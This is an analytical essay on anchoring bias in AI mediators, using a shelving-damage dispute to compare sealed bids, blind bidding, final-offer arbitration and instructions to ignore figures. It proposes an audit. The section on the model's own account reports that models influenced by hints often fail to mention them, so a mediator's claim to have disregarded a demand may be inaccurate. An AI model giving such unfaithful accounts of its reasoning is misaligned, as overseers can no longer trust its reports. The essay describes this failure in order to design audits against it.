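Suppose the blind estimate is 40,000 euros and *a* is 0.10. If the buyer demands 65,000 and the supplier offers 15,000, each figure is 25,000 from the estimate. The demand adds 2,500 euros and the offer subtracts the same amount, so the model recommends 40,000. If the buyer demands 240,000 instead, the demand adds 20,000, the offer still subtracts 2,500, and the recommendation rises to 57,500.

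The supplier can't match that. Offering nothing would subtract only 4,000 euros. To cancel out the demand, the supplier would have to offer minus 160,000 euros, as if the buyer owed it money. O'Toole and Boully make the same point about jury trials, where a plaintiff can always ask for more but a defendant can't go below zero.

Exchanging sealed figures simultaneously prevents a party from aiming at a particular midpoint, but it doesn't remove the reward for exaggerating. In the formula, each extra euro demanded adds ten cents whatever the supplier offers, so neither side would choose a different figure if it could see the other's.

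The imbalance is smaller if the pull fades as figures become less believable. With the values used earlier for a fading pull, the buyer's best demand of 100,000 euros adds about 6,600, and a supplier's offer of zero subtracts about 6,200. The recommendation is then about 40,500, close to the blind estimate and to the result if both parties had given honest figures. But if the supplier offers an honest 40,000, that offer subtracts nothing and the recommendation is 46,600, so a party that gives an honest figure loses out to one that calculates its figure for effect.

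Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, describes a "chilling effect" in human arbitration, in which parties who expect the arbitrator to compromise take extreme positions instead of negotiating. Extreme demands are risky in mediation, though, because the other side can walk away. In the bargaining experiment reported in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), more aggressive opening offers were associated with a higher risk of no deal, but with a better share when the two sides agreed.

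The formula is a simplification, and the evidence for it is thin. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* includes a test in which GPT-4 saw two experts' predictions together, such as 60°F and 76°F for the temperature in Ottawa. On eight of twelve questions, the predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's unaided answer, and its answer barely changed. On the other four, its answer changed much more, from 16 to 22 in one case and from 6 to 10 in another.

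The two anchors may have cancelled out, but a model that ignored its own view and took the midpoint would have given almost the same result, because in most of the eight cases the predictions seem to have been about equally far from the unaided answer. A better test would place one figure much further from that answer than the other, such as a demand for 240,000 euros against an offer of 15,000.

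Human arbitrators do something between the two. *Arbitrator Decision Making* found that the facts and the parties' offers influenced awards, and that arbitrators gave the offers less weight when they were far apart, which suggests that the offers' influence isn't constant.

### Compromises that lean

A model's answer might be presented as a compromise and still favour one side. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) prompted five small or mid-sized models with two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider, and gave both roles equal authority. Another model classified each answer and scored how far it leaned towards either role.

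Of the answers, 45% took one side and 30% offered a compromise. Of the compromises, 35% leaned to one side, but for the buyer-and-seller pair, 62% leaned towards the buyer and only 30% were in the middle. Half of all the answers didn't mention that the roles conflicted, although the models nearly always recognised a conflict when asked directly.

The study doesn't show that an AI mediator would favour the buyer of the shelving, because its models were told to act as both buyer and seller, whereas a mediator weighs what a buyer and a seller have written. The study's buyer was also a market role with no loss to prove, and no answer set an amount between two figures. In mediation, the word "compromise" is probably still poor evidence of balance, so an operator should compare the amount with the blind estimate rather than rely on the model's description of it.

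An exact midpoint is not necessarily fair either. Chen and colleagues give a sample dialogue from the AgentMediation simulation in which one party wants 8,000 yuan from another, who says he can pay at most 5,000. The AI mediator suggests 6,000, then describes 6,000 and 7,000 as not far apart. The parties end up discussing 6,500, which is halfway between 6,000 and 7,000 and also halfway between 5,000 and 8,000. Splitting the difference may be a good way to close a small gap once both sides have moved. But if the buyer of the shelving had started at 240,000 euros and the supplier at 15,000, it would lead to 127,500.

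### Counter-anchors in front of people

A counteroffer can be a *counter-anchor*, a low figure meant to pull the estimate back down. Studies of people have had mixed results on whether this works. The researchers who ran the judge experiments write in The Volokh Conspiracy that counter-anchors are not effective, because people tend to fix on one of the available figures. Campbell and colleagues likewise found that a low defence figure did little to counter a $5 million request.

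Jury consultants report much larger effects. O'Toole and Boully describe a 2020 study by Sound Jury Consulting, O'Toole's own firm, in which thousands of mock jurors considered a road accident case. The average award was $10 million lower when the defence suggested $2 million than when it named no figure. The firm sells this kind of advice. The article also doesn't give the average awards, so it is hard to judge how large the reduction was in proportion.

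These findings could all be right. If each juror fixes on one figure, a counter-anchor works by changing how many jurors choose the lower figure. A few jurors switching from a huge award to a small one could lower the average by millions, even if most awards stayed the same. Many arbitrators in the expropriation problem likewise adopted one side's valuation outright.

A counter-anchor can also backfire. O'Toole and Boully warn that some jurors take any defence figure as an admission of fault, and others see it as an attempt to pay as little as possible. They advise building the figure from separate items. In one case, the defence offered $50,000 to help a brain-injured plaintiff keep dogs again. The plaintiff hadn't asked for this, and jurors thought it generous beside a demand for $70 million.

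The supplier can follow this advice without seeing the demand. It can offer 25,000 euros for the shelves, 10,000 for the broken stock and a sum for goodwill based on any sales figures it has. This offer gives the model reasons as well as a number. A supplier that denies all fault can state that its figure applies only if the mediator finds it responsible.

### Blind bidding

Sealed figures still reward exaggeration if the mediator reads them. One solution is *blind bidding*, in which each party sends the amount it would settle for to a program, and nobody reads the figures. If the supplier's bid is at least as high as the buyer's, the case settles, usually at the midpoint. Otherwise the program reveals neither bid. Cybersettle began offering such a service for insurance claims in the late 1990s.

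No model or person estimates anything here, so there is nothing to anchor. A bid of 240,000 euros simply fails. Modest exaggeration can still pay, however. Suppose that the buyer would accept 35,000 euros rather than go on with the dispute, and thinks the supplier's bid is equally likely to be any amount from 20,000 to 60,000. If she bids *b* and the supplier bids *s*, she gains (*b* + *s*)/2 − 35,000 whenever *s* is at least *b*. Averaged over the supplier's possible bids, this gain is largest when

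*b* = (60,000 + 2 × 35,000) ÷ 3 = 43,333

The buyer should therefore ask for about 8,300 euros more than she would accept. This lowers the chance of settling from 62.5% to about 42%. If the supplier also offers less than it would pay, they can fail to settle even though both would have preferred a deal.

Blind bidding also takes no account of the facts. A buyer who urgently needs money will bid low, however strong the claim. Blind bidding works best as a first step, with an AI mediator taking over if the bids don't meet. The program must keep the failed bids secret, or they will become anchors.

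### Final-offer arbitration

In another design, *final-offer arbitration*, each party submits one figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two rather than a figure in between. An unreasonable figure is likely to lose, which gives both sides a reason to moderate. According to Powers, Carl Stevens proposed the method in 1966. Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since 1975, and some American states use versions of it for police officers and firefighters, who are not allowed to strike.

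The figures don't meet in the middle, as Farber, in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill, in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, both showed. Suppose that the arbitrator has an ideal award in mind and picks whichever figure is nearer. The parties don't know the ideal award, but both believe that it follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Call the demand *D*, the counteroffer *C* and their midpoint *m*. The demand wins if the ideal award is above *m*. If *F*(*m*) is the probability that it is below *m*, then

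expected award = *D* × (1 − *F*(*m*)) + *C* × *F*(*m*)

Raising the demand by one euro gains the claimant a euro whenever the demand wins, which is worth 1 − *F*(*m*). But it also moves the midpoint up by half a euro, which slightly lowers the chance of winning the gap between the figures. That costs (*D* − *C*) × *f*(*m*)/2, where *f* is the height of the bell curve. At the best demand, the gain and the cost are equal:

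1 − *F*(*m*) = (*D* − *C*) × *f*(*m*)/2

The same reasoning for a respondent who lowers the counteroffer gives

*F*(*m*) = (*D* − *C*) × *f*(*m*)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so *F*(*m*) must be one half, and the midpoint must be *μ*. Putting this back into either equation gives

*D* − *C* = 1/*f*(*μ*) = *σ*√(2π), or about 2.5*σ*

For the shelving, let *μ* be 40,000 euros and *σ* 10,000. The buyer should demand about 52,500 and the supplier should offer about 27,500. If the supplier does so, the buyer's options look like this:

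| Demand | Chance that the demand wins | Expected award |
|---|---|---|
| €45,000 | 65% | €38,800 |
| €52,500 | 50% | €40,000 |
| €60,000 | 35% | €39,000 |
| €80,000 | 8% | €31,900 |
| €240,000 | almost 0% | €27,500 |

An extreme demand now costs the buyer 12,500 euros on average. The table also shows that a buyer who can't afford to lose might ask for 45,000 and win more often, but would receive less on average. Farber found that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer, so a small shop could do worse than a large supplier with an equally good case.

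The gap between the two figures depends on how well the parties can predict the decider. A consistent model that both sides can try out in advance would make *σ* small and bring the figures together. Powers cites work by David Dickinson showing that optimism moves the figures apart, when each party expects the decider to favour it.

It also matters whether the decider chooses between whole packages or item by item. Suppose *σ* is 500 euros for the shelves, which have an invoice, and 10,000 for the goodwill, and the two are unrelated. If the decider chooses item by item, the buyer should add about 600 euros to the shelves and 12,500 to the goodwill. If the decider must accept one side's whole package, Powers's formula has the buyer add about 6,300 to each, and so ask for over 31,000 euros for shelves invoiced at 25,000. Choosing item by item keeps documented claims closer to the evidence,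 although the two sides' totals are slightly further apart.

### Whether an anchored decider spoils the result

The derivation assumes that the figures don't move the decider's ideal award. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984) likewise defines an appropriate award that depends on the facts, not the offers. But it also argues that the offers affect the actual award when an arbitrator is free to choose any amount. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) model an arbitrator who learns from the offers, after correcting for each side's reason to distort them. A language model that reads both figures before estimating the right award could easily violate the derivation's assumption.

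If both figures pull equally and the blind estimate keeps some weight, the same figure wins as would have won without the pull. The formula for two opposing figures can be rearranged into a weighted average of the blind estimate and the midpoint, and this average stays on the same side of the midpoint as the blind estimate.

Unequal pulls change the result. If only the demand pulls, with an index of 0.10, the buyer's chance of winning with 52,500 euros rises from 50% to about 56%, worth roughly 1,400 euros. A demand for 240,000 still loses. But at an index of 0.50, the supplier's offer of 27,500 would lose to any higher demand almost nine times in ten. Four of the small models in the SynAnchors table had an index of 0.50 or more on trivia questions. With such a model, final-offer arbitration could be far worse than letting the model choose its own amount.

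The forced choice also increases how much money order effects can cost a party. When a model is free to name any amount, reading the supplier's submission last might cost the buyer a few thousand euros. When it must pick one of the two figures and the order changes its pick, the buyer loses the whole 25,000-euro gap. In the set-ups Suttle and Lillis tested, the winner changed often enough for this to matter.

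A safer design takes the choice away from the model. The operator obtains a blind estimate, the parties submit sealed figures, and a program selects the figure nearer to the estimate. No model sees the figures, so the derivation's assumption holds as long as the masking works. The parties still have a reason to be moderate if they have agreed to be bound by the outcome. If either can reject it, as in an ordinary mediation, a party risks much less by exaggerating.

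In the binding version, if both parties submit absurd figures, one of them becomes the award, a danger that also worried Stevens. The operator could allow the program to reject both figures when neither falls within the range of the blind estimates, but parties who expect this have less to fear from exaggerating.

Decades of use in baseball and public employment show that final-offer arbitration is workable, but not that it makes the parties' figures reasonable. Showing that would require a comparison with similar disputes under ordinary arbitration. A limited search found no trial in which a language model, or a program using a model's blind estimate, chose between final offers.

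## Telling the model to ignore the figures

Masking needs a program that sorts the figures, and sealed bids need both parties to cooperate. An operator could instead leave the submissions alone and add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Do not let the amounts the parties ask for influence your estimate." Instructions meant to weaken an anchor come in several kinds, which would have to work in different ways:

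| Instruction | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Disregard the demand | Weaken the demand's effect on every part of the answer, although the model still reads it |
| Reason step by step | Produce a calculation that starts from the invoices, so that the final amount depends on them more than on the demand |
| Argue the opposite case | Add reasons for a lower amount to the text, to balance the facts that the demand made prominent |
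| Review your answer | Expose an error in the first amount, although the model now reads both that amount and the demand |

An instruction to ignore the demand doesn't remove it from the input. A model processes each word fragment using only the text up to that point, so if the instruction comes after the submissions, the model has already processed the rest of the file with the demand as part of its input. Putting the instruction first may change how the model processes the demand, but isn't guaranteed to.

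*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an irrelevant sentence about computers weakens a model's support for "Berlin" as the answer to a question about Germany. When the model makes its prediction, content from the irrelevant sentence can be present alongside the information that supports the right answer. Ignoring the sentence at that point does not by itself remove what it contributed earlier. Owusu and colleagues also found that the pathways carrying an anchor are in different layers in different models, so an instruction to ignore the figures that works in one model may fail in another.

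Arguing the opposite case could also make the recommendation too low when the demand is accurate. If the shelving buyer demands exactly what the collapse cost, for example, a list of reasons why the demand is too high could push the recommendation below the loss. A limited search found no test of how this instruction affects anchoring in language models.

### An early test on forecasts

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (December 2024), Lou and Sun tested the other three instructions on 62 questions from an online forecasting game, such as what the temperature would be during a beer festival in Ottawa. Each prompt included one background fact, usually a useful one like the previous Sunday's temperature. Some versions added a low figure and others a high one. For twelve of the questions, these figures were experts' predictions.

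GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times. Lou and Sun then tried to reduce the effect in GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the twelve questions with expert predictions, where it was strongest. Dividing the published differences between answers by the gaps between predictions gives these average anchoring indices:

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.89 | 0.88 |
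| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles before answering | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Telling the models to ignore the expert's forecast had almost no effect. Following the forecast was arguably reasonable without that instruction, but an index near 0.9 with it means the models clearly failed to comply.

The prompt's wording may have contributed to this failure. It described the figure as an expert's answer, asked the model to ignore it, and then presented it under the heading "Hints". It also combined the instruction to ignore the figure with another that asked the model to state its principles.

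Giving the model both experts' predictions worked better when they lay on either side of its unaided answer. GPT-4's unaided estimate of the Ottawa temperature was 68°F. When it was given one prediction, its average answer was about 61 or 76, depending on which one, even with step-by-step reasoning. When it was given both, the average was 68.5. But a mediator normally reads two opposing figures anyway.

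### Later tests

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning can remove one part of an anchor's effect and leave another. They told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes when it graded a summary. Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27 points. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered. But the grade was still 0.46 points lower than when the prompt contained no earlier score or revision notes, about the same drop as without the warning (0.43). Step-by-step reasoning made both effects worse, with each extra point in the earlier score raising the new one by 0.51 points and the drop reaching 0.63 points.

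This is more encouraging for a mediator than it looks, because if the size of the demand stops mattering, the buyer gains nothing by raising it from 60,000 euros to 240,000. The drop that remained may also have come from the revision notes rather than the score. However, the test used only one summary and one model, which is now old.

The same warning had mixed results on the marketing messages. Among 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, adding a wrong label to the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. But on the 222 messages that the older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 30% of the errors when the prompt left out the old label and only 23% when the prompt included it.

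Instructions can also overshoot. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards the user in 60 disputes between a user and another party. When they told it not to be biased in the user's favour, it leaned significantly towards the other party instead. They also had GPT-4.1 make yes-or-no decisions about people. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the average gap between its answers and those it gave without seeing that information from 3.85 to 4.64 logits. Asking it what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased the gap to 9.24.

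Jhang found a smaller overshoot in current models. The models first estimated how likely various outcomes of everyday situations were. In separate conversations, they were told that a particular outcome had happened and asked to set it aside and give the prediction they would have made from the situation alone. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, these predictions were lower on average than the original ones, although knowing the outcome would normally push them up. Claude's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside, so the instruction had an effect. Jhang doesn't identify the cause of the overshoot, and some of the models may have seen these public test items before.

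If a mediator overshot in this way, the buyer would receive less after a high demand than after none. But Jhang's anchoring test gives some reason for optimism, because most of the same models barely moved towards numbers that the prompt described as random. Telling a current model that a number is uninformative may work better than it did on GPT-4. A limited search found no test that directly told these models to ignore a party's figure.

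The evidence conflicts on whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that a reasoning model was less susceptible to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found anchoring in all seven models it tested on management decisions, and the effect did not reliably decline as they reasoned for longer. The study measured how much reasoning the models did, because the requested limits often had little effect. For example, GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens (word fragments) whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

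These results are compatible if reasoning helps only when it covers why someone named the figure. A buyer in a negotiation has an obvious reason to think about that. But the management study had only five anchoring questions and mostly short reasoning, so it is weak evidence about a model that works through a whole case file.

### People who are told to disregard something

Courts have long relied on instructions to disregard evidence. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) describes a well-designed experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers. Students read a summary of a murder case with weak evidence, and three of the four groups also learned that the defendant had made incriminating remarks in a recorded phone call.

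| What the students learned about the recording | Found the defendant guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it as evidence | 79% |
| They must disregard it because it was obtained illegally | 55% |
| They must disregard it because it was mostly inaudible | 24% |

The instruction worked completely when it gave people a reason to distrust the recording, but only partly when the recording was reliable and merely forbidden. Other studies of mock jurors have found mixed results on whether giving a reason helps. Instructions can also backfire. In a 1950s experiment, juries awarded an average of $37,000 when they learned the defendant was insured, and $46,000 when the judge also told them to disregard the insurance.

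The case materials reminded the judges whose awards rose after a failed settlement demand of $10 million that settlement talks were inadmissible. The same paper reports a second test with a low demand of $175,000. The mean award was $612,000 among the 53 judges who read that demand and $1.4 million among the 47 who didn't. The medians were much closer, at $500,000 and $600,000, so the low demand mainly reduced the number of large awards. Every group that saw a demand also saw the reminder, so the reminder may have reduced the effect a little, but it didn't remove it.

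An operator might therefore give the model a reason as well as an order, for example that claimants choose their own figures and often ask for several times their loss. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested something similar on models that checked whether documents were up to date. When a warning named a real defect in the record they were using, three of the four models went back to the documents and caught errors they had missed. But their false alarms rose back to about the level seen without the record. The models seemed to switch from trusting the record to trusting the documents, instead of weighing the two item by item. A mediator given a strong warning about the buyer's figures might likewise start to doubt the invoice for the shelves.

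### Why the model's own account proves little

A mediator told to disregard the demand may well write, "I have set aside the amount claimed and relied only on the evidence." This sentence is weak evidence that it did so. The model generates it from the same input as the recommendation, and the instruction makes such a sentence likely whether the model recommends 40,000 euros or 62,000. The statement can be false without the model being deceptive. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites research in which reasoning models whose answers had been changed by hints mentioned those hints less than half the time.

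A tester can't tell from a single answer what the model would have recommended if the demand had been different. Although nobody can find this out about a human judge, a tester can change one detail and run the case through the model again, as Christian and Mazor point out.

### An audit for the shelving case

The operator can check whether the instruction works as follows:

1. Prepare four versions of the buyer's submission. One replaces the demand with "[amount claimed]", and the others demand 60,000, 100,000 and 240,000 euros. Only the total and the amount for lost goodwill change, and both are hidden in the version without a demand. The supplier's submission, including its offer of 15,000, stays the same.
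2. Run each version 200 times with the instruction in the prompt. Use a new conversation each time and the same version of the model throughout. Put the buyer's submission first in half of the runs and the supplier's first in the other half.
3. Average the recommendations for each version. Compare each average with the one for the version without a demand, then calculate the anchoring index between neighbouring demands.
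4. Treat the instruction as inadequate if any average differs from the one without a demand by more than 2,000 euros, in either direction.

The limit of 2,000 euros is 5% of the 40,000-euro loss. That percentage is a judgement, and a dispute over millions might call for a stricter one. The limit is meant for an operator who wants the demand to have no weight at all. A limit in euros works better than a limit on the index, because the same 2,000-euro shift gives an index of 0.05 when the demands compared are 60,000 and 100,000 euros, but only 0.014 when they are 100,000 and 240,000.

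If the recommendations have a standard deviation of 5,000 euros from run to run, 200 runs per version will give each difference a 95% margin of error of about 1,000 euros. A model with no anchoring would then pass easily. If a result falls within 1,000 euros of the limit, the operator should do more runs.

These invented results show why the audit needs a version without a demand and one with a moderate demand:

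| Demand | Average recommendation without the instruction | Average recommendation with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| €60,000 | €44,300 | €43,000 |
| €100,000 | €46,600 | €43,000 |
| €240,000 | €42,100 | €43,000 |

Without the instruction, the anchoring effect fades at extreme demands, so a test using only demands of 60,000 and 240,000 would give an index of about −0.01. With the instruction, the index is zero between every pair of demands, but stating any demand still adds 3,000 euros. Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same pattern on the summary, except that their earlier scores lowered the grade.

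The runs without a demand need the instruction too. In the grading test, the warning raised GPT-4.1's score from 4.25 to 4.50 even when there was no earlier score to disregard. If only the runs with a demand included the instruction, the operator could mistake a change like this for an effect of the demand.

A fifth version could show whether the model responds to the demand or just to the number. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared statements meant to influence a model with versions that reversed their direction, negated them or replaced them with irrelevant information. The results varied between models. For the shelving, the operator could add "The buyer is not asking for 240,000 euros" to the version without a demand. If the recommendation rises, the number is affecting the model even though it is explicitly not a demand.

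The operator should repeat the audit on other files, especially ones with few documents, and whenever the model changes. If one model passes, that is weak evidence that another will, even if both come from the same developer. On Yang's measure of sensitivity to a stated error count, one Claude model scored 1.07 and another scored 0.46.

### Choosing between an instruction and masking

Instructing the model to ignore the figures takes far less work than masking them. In the test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the warning added about 6% to the tokens per call. An instruction also leaves the file complete, whereas masking can remove useful information.

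The operator can check that the figures in a file are masked before the model reads it, whereas nobody can tell from one recommendation whether the model followed an instruction to ignore them. An audit can show that the model usually complies on similar files, but the supplier can't be sure that it complied in this case unless the operator runs the audit on the supplier's own file.

Arbitration adds another difficulty, because the model would have to ignore the demand when it values the loss and then use the demand to cap the award. Letting a program apply the cap would be safer.

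If the amounts at stake justify the work, the operator should mask the demand and the counteroffer, and tell the model to ignore only the figures that have to stay in the file, such as the supplier's insurance limit. The operator can test that instruction by changing the limit from one million euros to five million and checking whether the estimate of the buyer's loss changes.
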